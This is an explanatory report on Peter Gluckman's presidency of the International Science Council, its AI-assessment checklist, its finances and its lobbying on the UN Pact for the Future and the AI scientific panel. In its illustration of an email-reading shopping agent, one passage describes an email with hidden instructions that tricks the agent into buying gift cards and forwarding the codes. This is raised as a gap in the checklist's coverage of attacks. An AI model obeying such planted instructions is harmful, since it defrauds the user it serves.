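# Peter Gluckman, the International Science Council and the role of scientists in global AI governance

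## Who is Peter Gluckman, and what is the International Science Council?

Peter Gluckman is a New Zealand paediatrician and biomedical scientist who was president of the International Science Council (ISC) from October 2021 to October 2026. The ISC is a non-governmental organisation based in Paris that brings together about 250 scientific unions, academies and research councils from the natural and social sciences. During his presidency, governments began to discuss international rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and the ISC looked for a role for scientists in that work. It published a checklist to help policy-makers examine new technologies and pressed the United Nations (UN) to use scientific evidence more regularly.

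Gluckman is not an AI researcher. According to the International Science Council (2021), his more than 700 papers deal with subjects such as growth, developmental physiology and evolutionary medicine. His experience relevant to AI policy is in science advice, meaning how governments and international bodies obtain and use scientific evidence in making decisions. From 2009 to 2018 he was the first chief science adviser to New Zealand's prime minister, and from 2012 he was also science envoy for the foreign ministry. From 2014 to 2021 he was the first chair of the International Network for Government Science Advice (INGSA), which trains and connects academics and officials who work on science advice.

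Science advisers commonly draw on scientific assessments, which are reports in which experts judge what the existing evidence shows. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But advisers often have to answer a minister before anyone has written such a report.

### The 2018 report on digital technology and wellbeing

Gluckman was writing about AI and society more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In August 2018, *Understanding wellbeing in the context of rapid digital and associated transformations* (Gluckman and Allen, 2018) proposed a way to trace how digital technology changes people's lives. Kristiann Allen, INGSA's secretary, had worked with Gluckman in the chief science adviser's office. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had asked INGSA for the study. The OECD already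 compared wellbeing across countries, but Gluckman and Allen thought its measures were not sensitive enough to detect the effects of digital technology.

They began with a concept paper, sent it to INGSA's network for comment, and tested a revised version at an expert workshop in London in April 2018. The paper's core is a grid that sets four kinds of technology (monitoring and information, automation, AI, and communication) against human "institutions". They use that word in the political economist Elinor Ostrom's broad sense, which includes unwritten norms as well as laws. The institutions run from the self (how a child learns, how an adult makes choices) through social life (friendships, groups) to civic life (journalism, courts, representative government). The user works through the grid and asks at each point what has changed or is changing.

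The answers are often mixed. Someone who relies on an algorithm for a decision may think less critically, for example, but may also benefit from data that nobody could use before. The workshop participants picked out five areas that deserved more attention from governments: child development and early learning, mental health, social inclusion and trust, personal and public security, and governance. For each, Gluckman and Allen listed things to monitor, gaps in policy and topics for research. The gaps included protections against algorithms that treat people unfairly in immigration, justice and credit decisions.

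In the report, Gluckman and Allen also argued that private companies were driving most of the change, that the public went along because the products were convenient, and that governments had been "relatively passive". Elections and markets both assume that voters and consumers make their own choices. Gluckman and Allen argued that the owners of a technology may be able to undermine both if they can manipulate those choices. They concluded that the stakes were too high to leave the matter to the market.

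The report offers little evidence about AI, which is one of the four technologies it covers and has no chapter of its own. It contains no new measurements, and Gluckman and Allen noted how little reliable data existed on many of the effects that worried them. They also acknowledged that their method reflects the viewpoint of people who grew up before the technology, and that ideas of privacy and autonomy differ between cultures. The report does show that Gluckman was interested early in the social effects of technology and liked to approach them with a structured set of prompts. The ISC's 2023 checklist took a similar form.

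### Members, government and powers of the ISC

The International Council for Science and the International Social Science Council merged in 2018 to form the ISC. Its members are national academies, research councils, international unions for single disciplines such as chemistry or mathematics, and, more recently, associations of young scientists. It had over 200 members when Gluckman took office and 266 when he left, according to Vox magazine's *Robbert Dijkgraaf is het nieuwe gezicht van de internationale wetenschap* (2026). They include academies from North and South Korea, Russia and Ukraine, China and Taiwan, and Israel and Palestine. Few other organisations can bring scientists from all these places into one discussion of AI.

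The members' general assembly is the ISC's highest authority. It elects the Governing Board and approves the budget. According to NACOSTI, Kenya's national science commission and an ISC member, the board has 17 members: the president, a president-elect, four vice-presidents and eleven ordinary members. The ISC had 24 permanent staff at the end of 2024, according to its *Activity and Achievement Report* (2025), and a liaison officer in New York dealt with the UN.

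With these means the ISC can convene experts, publish and advise. In its work on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, for example, the ISC obtained a grant jointly with the UN's disarmament office, asked its members for nominations, and appointed ten experts to advise the diplomats who were trying to strengthen the treaty. The method scales up reasonably well. In 2025 the ISC engaged some 850 experts across all its activities, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

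The ISC is an association under French law, so it cannot regulate AI, inspect a company's models, require a state to follow its advice or penalize a developer for ignoring its papers.

The International Science Council's (ISC's) members nevertheless wanted it to have more influence. The minutes of its October 2021 assembly, in *List of documents for the Third ISC General Assembly (2025)* (2025), record a poll in which 89% of members supported making it the major channel for scientific advice to intergovernmental bodies. Gluckman saw a more modest role for the ISC as a broker between those bodies and the world's scientists, and said it could not be expert in every field.

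It is also unclear how far the ISC speaks for its members. In 2021 some of them pointed out that an ISC position can cause trouble for an academy in its own country. According to the minutes in the International Science Council's *2025 General Assembly* (2025), members raised the subject again in January 2025, asking how the ISC made sure that they endorsed its publications. Gluckman replied that quick statements did not need their approval but policy papers should have it, and he asked the staff to think about a procedure. This suggests the ISC had no settled procedure when its checklist came out, so it would be a mistake to read the checklist as the agreed view of 250 organisations.

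### Budget and funders

The ISC operates on about €6 million a year. The figures below, in millions of euros, come from the finance section of its activity report. The 2024 figures are estimates from that November, and the percentages are calculated from the other columns.

| Year | Membership dues | Grants | Other income | Total income | Grants as share of income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
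| 2021 | 2.95 | 2.71 | 0.17 | 5.83 | 47% | 5.78 |
| 2022 | 2.75 | 2.57 | 0.80 | 6.12 | 42% | 6.22 |
| 2023 | 2.90 | 2.76 | 0.65 | 6.31 | 44% | 7.49 |
| 2024 | 2.97 | 2.97 | 0.16 | 6.11 | 49% | 6.60 |

The yearly shares overstate the weight of grants, because money the ISC carries over from one year to the next appears in both. The totals for 2022–2024 avoid this double counting. In those three years the ISC took in €15.6 million, of which €8.6 million came from dues and €5.2 million, about a third, came from grants.

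About 30 members asked the International Science Council (ISC) for relief from their dues in 2022–2024, and it granted nearly every request, so a growing membership brought in hardly any more money. Grants paid around 18% of staff salaries in 2023 and 2024, but the ISC called them short-term, insecure and administratively burdensome. The large deficit in 2023 was less alarming than it looks, because the ISC had planned to spend reserves that built up during the pandemic. But by the end of 2024 it had only about €275,000 left in general reserves, plus €1.5 million set aside in case of insolvency.

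Most of the ISC's large funders are governments, public agencies or academies. France lent the ISC its Paris building rent-free, a benefit worth more than €300,000 a year, and added €100,000 in cash. The United States National Science Foundation gave 1.9 million over five years for work on sustainability (the accounts list the sum in euros in one place and in dollars in another). The China Association for Science and Technology, itself an ISC member, gave €300,000 to involve younger researchers, and New Zealand's government gave about €335,000 for work on scientific freedom. Sweden's aid agency had earlier paid roughly €14 million for research programmes that ended in 2022–2023. Australia committed 10 million Australian dollars to a regional office, which the Australian Academy of Science hosts. In April 2026 the European Commission added €1.2 million over three years for the secretariat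 of an international dialogue on research cooperation, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EC transfers secretariat of the multilateral dialogue to the International Science Council* (2026).

No AI company appears among the ISC's funders for 2022–2024, which is relevant to its independence. Only one of the main grants was for work on AI. Canada's International Development Research Centre gave €450,000 for a three-year study of how AI and other new technologies affect science in poorer countries. That grant would not have paid for a standing assessment of AI's risks.

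Members could see that the ISC's aims exceeded its resources. At the assembly in January 2025, some called the draft strategy overly ambitious, and one suggestion was that the ISC concentrate on a single theme, such as AI, for three to five years. Gluckman told them that he and his successor were preparing a major fundraising plan.

### The dates of Gluckman's presidency

Gluckman became president-elect in 2018 and took office on 15 October 2021. The ISC announced a three-year term at the time, so early biographies list his presidency as ending with the 2024 general assembly. The assembly was postponed to 29–30 January 2025, when Gluckman presided over it in Muscat, Oman. In February 2024 the members had approved staggered terms so that the whole board would no longer leave at once, which is probably why Gluckman stayed on after Muscat.

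The planned successor also changed. In 2021 the members had elected Motoko Kotani of Tohoku University as president-elect, but Kotani stayed on the board as a vice-president instead. The International Science Council's *ISC General Assembly elects new Governing Board members* records that in the election before the Muscat assembly, members chose Robbert Dijkgraaf, a theoretical physicist and former Dutch education minister. Dijkgraaf joined the board as president-elect and became president almost 21 months later.

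Gluckman handed the presidency to Dijkgraaf in Beijing, at a members' meeting held midway between assemblies. IRDR's *Breaking Silos* (2026), a notice from a disaster-research programme affiliated with the ISC, dates the Beijing events to 19–24 October 2026. Vox magazine reports that Dijkgraaf had just taken over when he spoke to a Dutch reporter on the Friday evening, so the change happened on or just before 23 October. Gluckman had served five years. The length of Dijkgraaf's term is less clear. The Vox article gives it as four years, but a list in the International Science Council's *NEC report* (2026) has him on the board as president until 2028.

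### The UN bodies and agreements

Gluckman's dealings with the UN involved several bodies with similar names. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, is unrelated to the ISC's own general assembly. The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and can appoint advisers, but cannot commit states to anything.

The ISC helped to re-establish the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, and in 2023 it joined the network of scientific institutions that supports the board. With UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, it also runs the secretariat of the Group of Friends on Science for Action. This informal group of countries, which also dates from 2023, argues for more use of science in UN decisions. The ambassadors of Belgium, India and South Africa chair it.

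The High-level Advisory Body on AI dealt with AI alone. The Secretary-General formed this group of experts in October 2023 to recommend how states should govern AI internationally. It could propose new institutions, but only the member states could create them.

In September 2024, states adopted the Pact for the Future at the Summit of the Future in New York. The Pact is a broad political agreement on subjects from peace and development to science, and it is not legally binding. In the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact that covers digital technology, states committed to create both a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

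The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers. The panel produces scientific assessments and has no authority to make rules. Governments and others discuss possible rules at a meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

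## Why did the ISC publish a checklist instead of assessing AI itself?

The ISC considered becoming an independent assessor of AI and decided against it. Gluckman described the decision in Paris in April 2024, in his *Speech at the launch of international technology framework*. He said "leading scientists" had approached him with the idea about eighteen months earlier, as the debate over AI intensified. He called it "superficially appealing", but after many discussions in New York, Geneva, Paris and Brussels, he and his colleagues concluded that it was impractical. They also concluded that everyone was missing something more basic, an account of what a government should consider before deciding whether to regulate.

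Gluckman did not name the scientists or explain why the role was impractical. The ISC's small staff and budget were probably part of the reason, since an assessor would have to keep up with new models and research.

The ISC had given a slightly different account six months before the speech. In *A framework for evaluating rapidly developing digital and related technologies* (2023), the discussion paper that contains the first version of the checklist, the ISC wrote that academics and policy experts had proposed the checklist itself, and that the ISC had considered a "non-governmental assessment process" along the way. The two accounts are compatible if different people asked for different things, or if the request changed during the talks. Gluckman's date is also imprecise. Eighteen months before the speech was October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

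### The proposal for a G20 panel

Three scientists whom the ISC consulted had publicly called for an international study of new technology. In *G20 must set up an international panel on technological change*, Rees, Sondhi and VijayRaghavan (2023) urged the G20 group of large economies to examine the speed and effects of technological change. They wanted India, which was hosting the G20 that year, to use the opportunity. Martin Rees is a former president of the Royal Society and a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Shivaji Sondhi is a physicist at Oxford, and K VijayRaghavan was principal scientific adviser to India's government.

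They may be the "leading scientists" in Gluckman's speech, since the ISC thanks all three by name in both versions of the checklist and cites their article in the second, *A guide for policy-makers* (2024). But neither Gluckman nor the ISC credits them with the request in these documents. Their article also made a different proposal, for a panel that governments would set up through the G20, with no special role for the ISC.

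They appear to have returned to the subject in February 2026 with *Dealing with the tsunami of AI and other new tech* in the Hindustan Times. The writers recalled proposing a G20 panel in the same newspaper three years earlier. In the opening, which the trade site Telecomlive reposted, they explained that the major powers had first needed a shared understanding of what was happening. By 2026 they were more worried about speed. They compared many political and economic arrangements to water that is still liquid above its boiling point and can abruptly turn to steam. This time they asked governments to appoint senior science and technology advisers to analyse and forecast transformative technologies. That is a smaller request than asking for an international panel, and the role is close to the job Gluckman once held in New Zealand.

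### The ISC's reasons for a checklist

The ISC's main argument was that a step was missing between principles and rules. UNESCO, the OECD, the European Commission and others had already published high-level principles for AI. These are easy to agree on, but a regulator who accepts that AI should be fair still has to decide what to examine in a particular product. "What would you regulate and why?" Gluckman asked in the launch speech. He thought it almost meaningless to jump from high-level principles to general regulation of such a fast-moving technology.

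Gluckman also argued that any assessment of AI depends on how it is used. Koi Tū, the New Zealand think tank he directs, reported in its release *NZ researchers drive work on international AI framework* that he wanted governments to ask whether they should permit a specific technology or use, and what its risks and side effects would be. He did not think industry could answer those questions alone. The ISC made a similar point about independence, saying that most of the voices in the debate came from companies or the major technological powers.

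The ISC's other argument was that claims for and against AI are "often hyperbolic" and hard to assess, and it wanted more detailed and better calibrated judgements. This is a good reason for an assessment but a weaker one for a checklist. Someone who hears that AI will soon eliminate most office jobs can use the checklist to confirm that job losses are a relevant subject, but they need someone to review the evidence to find out whether the claim is exaggerated.

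The ISC wrote in 2023 that its output "would not act as an assessment body", and it offered both versions of the checklist for use in any formal assessments that others might set up. It therefore left judging the evidence to others at a time when no international body was clearly going to do it.

### How dangerous did Gluckman and the ISC think AI was?

In both versions the ISC wrote that there were enough "credible and expert voices" on AI to encourage "a relatively precautionary approach". It also wrote that some harmful consequences of the technology "could be existential in magnitude". It gave no probability and did not define "existential", which in debates about AI usually means human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. It also did not say what precaution would require, for example whether a developer should delay a release until outsiders have tested the model.

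Gluckman's own remarks were mostly about society. In Koi Tū's *Call for framework to evaluate new AI tech*, a release from October 2023, he complained that the debate was simplistic, with people saying a technology will either create a "nirvana" or "destroy the world". He thought people have always used every technology for good and bad, so the task is to make the good uses more likely and prevent the bad ones. He also thought the meaning of a bad use had widened from weapons that kill people, such as bombs, to include damage to mental health and society. In the April 2024 release he added damage to democracy.

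The headline of Dunkley's article, *AI 'as dangerous as a nuclear bomb', says Peter Gluckman*, is much more alarming. It seems inconsistent with Gluckman's complaint about extreme claims, and a headline is weak evidence of what he meant by the comparison.

Hema Sridhar, a former chief science adviser at New Zealand's defence ministry who drafted both versions with Gluckman, was more direct. In an interview for Newshub's *New Zealanders warned they need 'transition plan'* (2023), Sridhar agreed that there were "certainly some existential threats that we need to address", but added that AI "is not happening to us" and that humans still have a role to play.

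### What is on the checklist?

The checklist is a table of items, each with one or more sample questions. The 2023 version has 66 items and the 2024 version has 74. The ISC sorts them into five categories. The questions below paraphrase those in the 2024 version.

| Category | Items in 2023 | Items in 2024 | Sample questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing (of individuals, social life and civic life) | 25 | 29 | Can users opt out, or challenge the output? Will it be harder to hold someone accountable? |
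| Trade and economy | 7 | 9 | Would a failure of the system disrupt essential services? |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | Does the energy come from renewable sources or fossil fuels? |
| Geopolitics | 6 | 7 | Are technology companies gaining power that only states used to have? |
| Technology (data, model and tasks) | 27 | 27 | How autonomous are the system's actions? Is the dataset fit for purpose? |

The ISC intended the checklist for governments, regulators, trade negotiators, civil society and companies. It suggested that governments could use the checklist to draft a national AI strategy or look for gaps in existing law, and that organisations could build on it for impact assessments under the European Union's AI Act. The ISC also suggested that the checklist could help people anticipate new risks, and noted that the checklist's categories broadly matched those in the interim report of the UN's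 High-level Advisory Body on AI.

The ISC expects users to consider every item on the checklist and gives none of them priority. Users may quickly dismiss an item as irrelevant, but they have to consider it first. Gluckman compared this to a pilot's checklist, which pilots still have to go through when they think there is nothing to ask. The rule makes sense for a technology with so many uses, because a health ministry might otherwise never think about energy, or a trade ministry might never think about children.

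The comparison fails once the questions are answered, though. A pilot knows the fuel gauge should show enough for the flight, and doesn't take off if it shows less. The question "Is there an effect on meaningful human contact?" on the ISC's list has no correct answer, and no answer to it stops a launch.

According to the ISC's colour-coded web edition of the guide, 38 of the checklist's 74 items come from a 2022 OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, and 17 from Gluckman and Allen's 2018 report on digital wellbeing. The other 19 are new, including everything on geopolitics and the environment. The borrowing from the OECD explains why many of the technical items are descriptive, such as the scale of the dataset or whether developers trained the model centrally. A regulator who answers these will know more about the system but may be no closer to knowing whether it is safe.

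The existential harm that the ISC mentions in its introduction also has no clear place among the checklist's 74 items. None is about whether people could lose control of a system, or whether it could help someone cause mass deaths. The closest items are about the system's autonomy, military uses and whether AI could "change the course of human evolution".

### What changed between October 2023 and April 2024?

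The ISC published the first version the week before the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom and invited comments. According to RNZ's *New report on how to maximise benefits of AI and gene editing* (2024), the ISC released the second version on 23 April 2024. It had added ten items and removed two.

Several additions filled obvious gaps. They cover whether a system has military as well as civilian uses, its energy source, the misuse of Indigenous knowledge, the "AI divide" between people with and without access, and effects on research integrity and trust in science. The remaining five cover self-expression, dependence on machines, compatibility between countries' systems, public acceptance, and the risk that rival blocs develop conflicting rules.

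The ISC removed an item on trade agreements and an equity item on whether a technology would reduce or increase economic, social, educational and geographical inequality. The new item on the AI divide covers only part of the equity item. For example, a hiring system that both rich and poor applicants can use might still favour the rich ones. The AI divide item would not cover this, but others, such as those on human rights, might.

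A small cut to the question on evaluation is harder to understand. In 2023 the ISC asked whether methods were available to evaluate a system's output "or deal with unforeseen emergent properties", meaning abilities or behaviour that the developers did not expect. In 2024 it asked only about evaluating output, although the introduction to that year's guide still warns that some properties may appear only after release. An official who works from the spreadsheet alone would no longer see a prompt to consider such properties.

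The ISC's plans for the checklist also shrank. In 2023 it wanted to "produce and maintain" the list and, depending on the response, to form a diverse expert working group to develop it. The 2024 guide has no such working group and no promise to maintain the list. Losing that promise matters more than losing any single item would, because AI changes every few months.

### An illustration: an AI agent that reads email and shops

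The ISC has not published a worked example, so this one is only an illustration. Suppose a company wants to sell a personal AI agent that reads a user's email and buys things without being told to each time. For example, it might choose and pay for a gift when a friend's birthday is coming up. A regulator goes through the 2024 checklist before deciding whether to allow the product, and quickly finds problems under four of the items.

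| Item | Problem it brings up | Decision left to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The agent reads messages from people who never agreed to this | How much benefit to the user would justify it |
| Optionality | The user may learn of a purchase only after paying | Whether a right to a refund is enough |
| Human involvement | The agent may spend money without approval | Above what sum it must ask first |
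| Rule of law | The user, the developer and the shop may blame each other for a wrong order | Who has to pay |

The privacy question is useful here because a regulator who thought only about the buyer might miss the friends and colleagues whose messages the agent reads, and they are the people most likely to object.

The checklist is less help with fraud. A criminal could send an email with hidden instructions that trick the agent into buying gift cards and forwarding the codes, but no item deals directly with attacks on a system. A careful regulator might consider attacks under autonomy or evaluation, but only if they already had them in mind. The checklist also leaves out commissions, which the developer might earn when the agent picks certain shops. The "business model" item, where a regulator might expect to find this, covers which business function uses the system and whether the setting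 is private, public or non-profit.

Then the regulator has to weigh the answers. Suppose the agent saves a blind user several hours a week, places a wrong order once in every thousand purchases, and reads thousands of messages from other people. Making it ask before every purchase would prevent most wrong orders, but it would also remove much of the convenience and would not help the people whose messages it reads. Two regulators could give identical answers to all 74 items, yet one could approve the product and the other ban it. The checklist would help by showing them that they agree on the facts and disagree about what matters, but it would not resolve that disagreement.

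### Has anyone used the checklist?

The ISC set no weights or thresholds for the checklist. It also left out case studies, which some commenters on the first version had suggested, because they would be "a significant undertaking" and might narrow how different groups see the checklist. It thought policy-makers should develop case studies with experts who know the local context.

This argument has some merit, because countries differ over privacy and over how much a state should protect people from their own choices, and a global scientific body has no special authority to settle such differences. The same reasoning supports leaving out weights. It is a much weaker argument against publishing even one trial of the checklist. Two or three teams in different countries could have applied it to the same product and compared their answers, without binding anyone to them. They would have found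 out which items people misunderstand and whether the checklist catches problems that officials would otherwise miss.

In 2023 the ISC wrote that better decisions "are more likely" if users consider every area of the checklist, but no trial has tested this central claim. In 2024 it softened the wording to "seem more likely", which is fairer. But *Unlocking the Future* (2024), an ISC promotional article, described the guide as a "validated taxonomy". The guide reports favourable comments from experts and policy-makers, but these do not amount to validation.

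The ISC tried to get the checklist to officials. New Zealand's ambassador to France hosted the launch reception, and the country's science and technology minister, Judith Collins, was a guest. The ISC released an editable spreadsheet and planned to share the guide at a ministerial lunch on AI during an OECD meeting that week. A year later it was still promoting the checklist in *Science and AI for the SDGs* (2025), a set of slides for a UN forum on science and technology, but the slides named no users.

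No government or agency appears to have said publicly that it used the checklist, though some may have done so without announcing it. In 2023, Sridhar suggested that users record their assessment of a technology and return to it in a year or two to see which risks had materialised. That would be a good test of the checklist, but no one appears to have published one.

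## What did the ISC ask of the United Nations, and what was adopted?

The ISC asked UN member states to use scientific evidence in all their work and to give scientists a regular role in the General Assembly. In September 2024 the states accepted the general aim but not the regular role. They also committed to create a scientific panel on AI, which the ISC had not requested in either of its papers on the Pact for the Future.

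### How does the ISC reach diplomats?

The ISC has no seat at the UN. In 2021 a steering group advised it to seek permanent observer status in the General Assembly, which would let it follow the Assembly's work and usually allow it to speak. Three years later, in its activity report, the ISC called this only "a potential long-term goal". For now, it relies on its staff and on meetings that others run.

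In 2023 the ISC appointed its liaison officer in New York, who follows debates, gets to know the countries' missions and looks for subjects on which scientists could contribute. By late 2024 the ISC also had a list of more than 700 experts to offer when a UN body needed one. It had helped scientists take part in UN discussions of AI through the African Group, the bloc of African states. The ISC says its leaders held around 25 meetings with diplomats and UN officials in New York in 2025.

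A more formal channel is the Scientific and Technological Community Major Group, which the ISC leads with the World Federation of Engineering Organizations. The UN uses major groups to hear from parts of society such as farmers, businesses and trade unions. They can submit papers and make statements at the yearly review of the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. The group does not work mainly on AI, but it took part in consultations on the Pact. In a December 2023 statement, the S&T Major Group (2023) asked every country to develop or improve its own system of science advice, because advice at the UN depends on governments being able to use it at home. The closest promise in the Pact is Action 29, which the International Science Council quotes in an article on the agreement. States promised to help developing countries strengthen their "science, technology and innovation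 capacities", a broader aim that could include science advice.

The Group of Friends on Science for Action is probably the ISC's most useful channel, because its members are governments and can propose wording in a negotiation. Its three chair countries announced it on 12 April 2023. The ISC wanted countries to use the group to compare how they use science and to ask scientists about subjects they chose themselves. By the end of 2024 the group had held two official meetings, and the ISC had found speakers for briefings that reached representatives of more than 40 states.

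The ISC says it inspired the group, but Csaba Kőrösi, then president of the General Assembly, also helped. According to Arctic Portal's *UN launch of Group of Friends for a greater role of science*, he had made science a priority and organised the briefing at which the three countries launched the group.

### What did the ISC want in the Pact?

The diplomats who led the negotiations circulated the first full text, called the "zero draft", in January 2024. The ISC had already sent them general requests for each chapter in its *Pact for the Future* (2023), dated 31 December and revised on 7 February. On 12 February it sent line-by-line edits to the draft in its *Pact for the Future* (2024).

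The December paper mentions AI in one sentence, in the chapter on peace and security. The ISC named AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, as fast-developing technologies with "limited oversight, large implications in terms of misuse, and large potential benefits". It asked states to emphasise the importance of involving scientists in identifying and assessing these risks and benefits. In an endnote, the ISC referred negotiators to its checklist and to a report on hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes.

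The February edits do not mention AI. In a general comment, the ISC repeated its request about scientists and noted that the General Assembly had already stressed the importance of consulting experts from industry, research and civil society. But it proposed no wording on this for the chapter, only wording about using science and technology to benefit peace. This looks like a missed opportunity, since negotiators argue over specific words and a sympathetic diplomat would have had to write the sentence from scratch.

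The ISC put more effort into separating science from technology. It complained that the zero draft conflated the two, and proposed that states commit to "engaging more systematically with science" as well as to harnessing technology. In its view, science helps governments understand a problem and judge possible solutions. The distinction matters for AI because a government could fund data centres and AI start-ups and count this as support for "science and technology" without ever asking scientists whether the products work.

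The most ambitious request was for a standing scientific role in the General Assembly. The options in the December paper included:

- a regular meeting of scientists and policy-makers during the Assembly's high-level segment, when national leaders attend
- guidance for national delegations on how to consult experts before they come
- regular briefings by experts during the Assembly's proceedings
- a list of policy priorities before each annual session, with a call for scientific evidence on them.

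The last of these would have let states planning a resolution on AI ask for evidence months ahead, and would have given small countries without AI experts the same material as large ones. The ISC wrote that experts had drawn on "large bodies of evidence" to identify such options. However, three of its six options came from a briefing that Espey and Casarin had written for the Group of Friends in 2023, with input from the ISC. The ISC was therefore partly citing people it had worked with, though the options may still be good ideas.

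In February the ISC reduced all this to "an enhanced science-policy interface", which can mean almost any arrangement between scientists and officials. States could have accepted it without changing how the Assembly works.

### Which requests did states accept?

| ISC request | What states adopted in September 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use more scientific evidence in decisions | A commitment to increase the use of science in policy-making | Met in general terms |
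| Involve scientists in assessing what new technologies mean for peace and security | A commitment to a scientific panel on AI, but no similar panel for synthetic biology | Partly met |
| Treat science and technology as different things | A separate commitment on science in policy-making, though most of the text still groups science with technology and innovation | Partly met |
| Give scientists a standing role in the General Assembly | No such role | Ignored |

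The commitment to use more science in policy-making advances the ISC's cause, and an article in Common Dreams' *Transforming the Global Scientific System* counted it among the Pact's key action items. But the commitment has no deadline, and national leaders will not review how states have carried out the Pact as a whole until the General Assembly session that opens in September 2028.

On technology, the adopted text matches the ISC's request less closely than it appears to. The ISC made its request in the chapter on peace and security, where military uses of AI are the obvious concern. States put the panel in the Global Digital Compact instead. In the peace and security chapter, they promised to keep assessing the risks of military AI in consultation with "relevant stakeholders", without naming scientists specifically.

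The ISC was not satisfied with the arrangements for scientists. At a UN forum on science and technology in 2025, it was still arguing that states should replace ad hoc consultation with "structured, continuous engagement".

### Where did the scientific panel on AI come from?

States included the panel and the global dialogue in the Compact after the High-level Advisory Body on AI had recommended both, according to *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an article from the sustainable development think tank IISD.

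The full recommendation is in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The Advisory Body wanted a panel of experts from many disciplines who would serve voluntarily and in a personal capacity. They would have three tasks:

- Each year they would report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, and identify where scientists agree and where they need more research.
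- Each quarter they would publish a digest on areas in which AI could help to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals.
- They would write extra reports when new risks or serious gaps in governance appeared.

The Advisory Body mainly argued that companies with expensive AI laboratories know far more than everyone else, including most governments. It thought countries could pool their knowledge most efficiently at the global level, and took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation as models. This is close to the assessment role the ISC had considered and rejected.

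The panel was also a temporary substitute for an international AI agency, which the Secretary-General had asked the Advisory Body to consider. The Advisory Body decided not to recommend an agency yet, but wrote that states might need one with powers of inspection and enforcement if the risks became more serious, for example if developers were about to build systems that nobody could control. It suggested that the scientific panel commission research on this question, because waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late.

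In the Compact, states accepted the idea of a panel but left most of the details for later. They agreed that it should have a geographically balanced membership and assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news site, describes the panel's aim as giving international deliberations the best available evidence. According to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, informal talks began on 17 January 2025, a zero draft followed on 19 March, and negotiators had reached a fourth revision by 17 July. The General Assembly established the panel in August.

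### Did the ISC take part in the talks on AI?

There is no known submission in the ISC's own name to the Advisory Body, the Compact or the 2025 consultation on the panel, although the ISC could have contributed to all three. The public consultation on the Compact ran until 30 April 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, and the Advisory Body invited comments on its interim report. For the panel, the UN accepted written contributions from 1 to 21 February 2025 and held an online meeting for outside organisations, with three minutes for each speaker (United Nations, 2025). The ISC may have spoken privately to the people involved, but there is no record of what it would have asked for.

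*A Science Chapter* (2023), a submission on the Compact on the UN's website, is from ISC Intelligence in Science, a different organisation with the same initials as the International Science Council. The Council is one of the founding supporters of the Coalition for Digital Environmental Sustainability (CODES), which made two written submissions on the Compact, including its *Action Plan for a Sustainable Planet in the Digital Age* (2022), and another to the Advisory Body. CODES works on the environmental effects of digital technology and speaks for a coalition that includes UN agencies and the German and Kenyan governments, so its submissions are not evidence of what the Council thought about governing AI.

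The Royal Society, Britain's science academy and an ISC member, responded to the Compact consultation in April 2023 and published its response that August (Royal Society, 2023). The response covered AI regulation, data protection, accountability for discrimination and misleading content, and shared digital resources. It drew on reports the Society had already written, so it may not have taken much work. The ISC could have done something similar with its checklist, although the first version came out six months after the consultation closed.

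The ISC did have some contact with people around the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its 2024 guide thanks Amandeep Gill, the UN technology envoy, who was a member of the Advisory Body and whose office housed its secretariat. The acknowledgement shows that Gill helped the ISC in some way, but it isn't evidence that the ISC influenced him. The first version of the checklist appeared two months before the Advisory Body's *Interim Report* (2023), whose risk categories the ISC found broadly similar to its own. The Advisory Body could have reached similar categories without borrowing from the checklist, because the ISC had taken most of its items from older public sources, and two groups listing the effects of AI will both include jobs, privacy and security.

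The Advisory Body's list of consultations in 2024 includes a Royal Society workshop and a meeting with the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, whose network the ISC belongs to. The ISC is not on the list. This is weak evidence that it did not take part, since the list names events rather than attendees.

### Did the ISC influence the Pact?

In its activity report, the ISC wrote that its submissions "ensured that science was recognized as essential to sustainable decision-making", and said the Pact's coverage of science, technology and digital cooperation reflected its advocacy. But states had planned a chapter on those subjects before the ISC sent either paper. The chapter was already in the Pact's outline, which the ISC's December paper follows.

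Much of the chapter's content was also already in the zero draft. In its February edits, the ISC praised the draft for covering trust in science, collaboration across disciplines, science advisory bodies and stronger links between science and policy, and asked negotiators to keep these topics. The December paper might have helped to get them included, but so might many other things. The ISC cited resolutions in which states had already endorsed evidence-based policy-making to support its edits. This is sensible lobbying, because diplomats accept familiar language more easily, but it makes the ISC's contribution very hard to identify.

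Many others wanted similar things. In its *Policy Brief on Science, Innovation and Digital Technology*, the International Environment Forum, another non-governmental group, called for an independent international science panel on the Earth system. Rees, Sondhi and VijayRaghavan had proposed their G20 panel on technology in 2023. Technology companies were lobbying too, and the trade association CCIA (2024) sent comments on both the Compact and the Advisory Body's interim report. States could easily have adopted the same general sentences about science even if the ISC had sent nothing.

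The Group of Friends is a more plausible route to influence. The ISC credits the group with getting science-informed decision-making into the Pact, and the group's three chairs could negotiate directly. But the ISC helps to run the group, so it was describing its own success, and it did not identify any wording that the group had added or saved. The ISC was also visible at the Summit of the Future, where it had eight speakers. Around the same time, Gluckman gave a keynote address, *Building bridges through science diplomacy*, at a side event in the UN's headquarters, but a speech at a side event is unlikely to change a text that diplomats have spent months negotiating.

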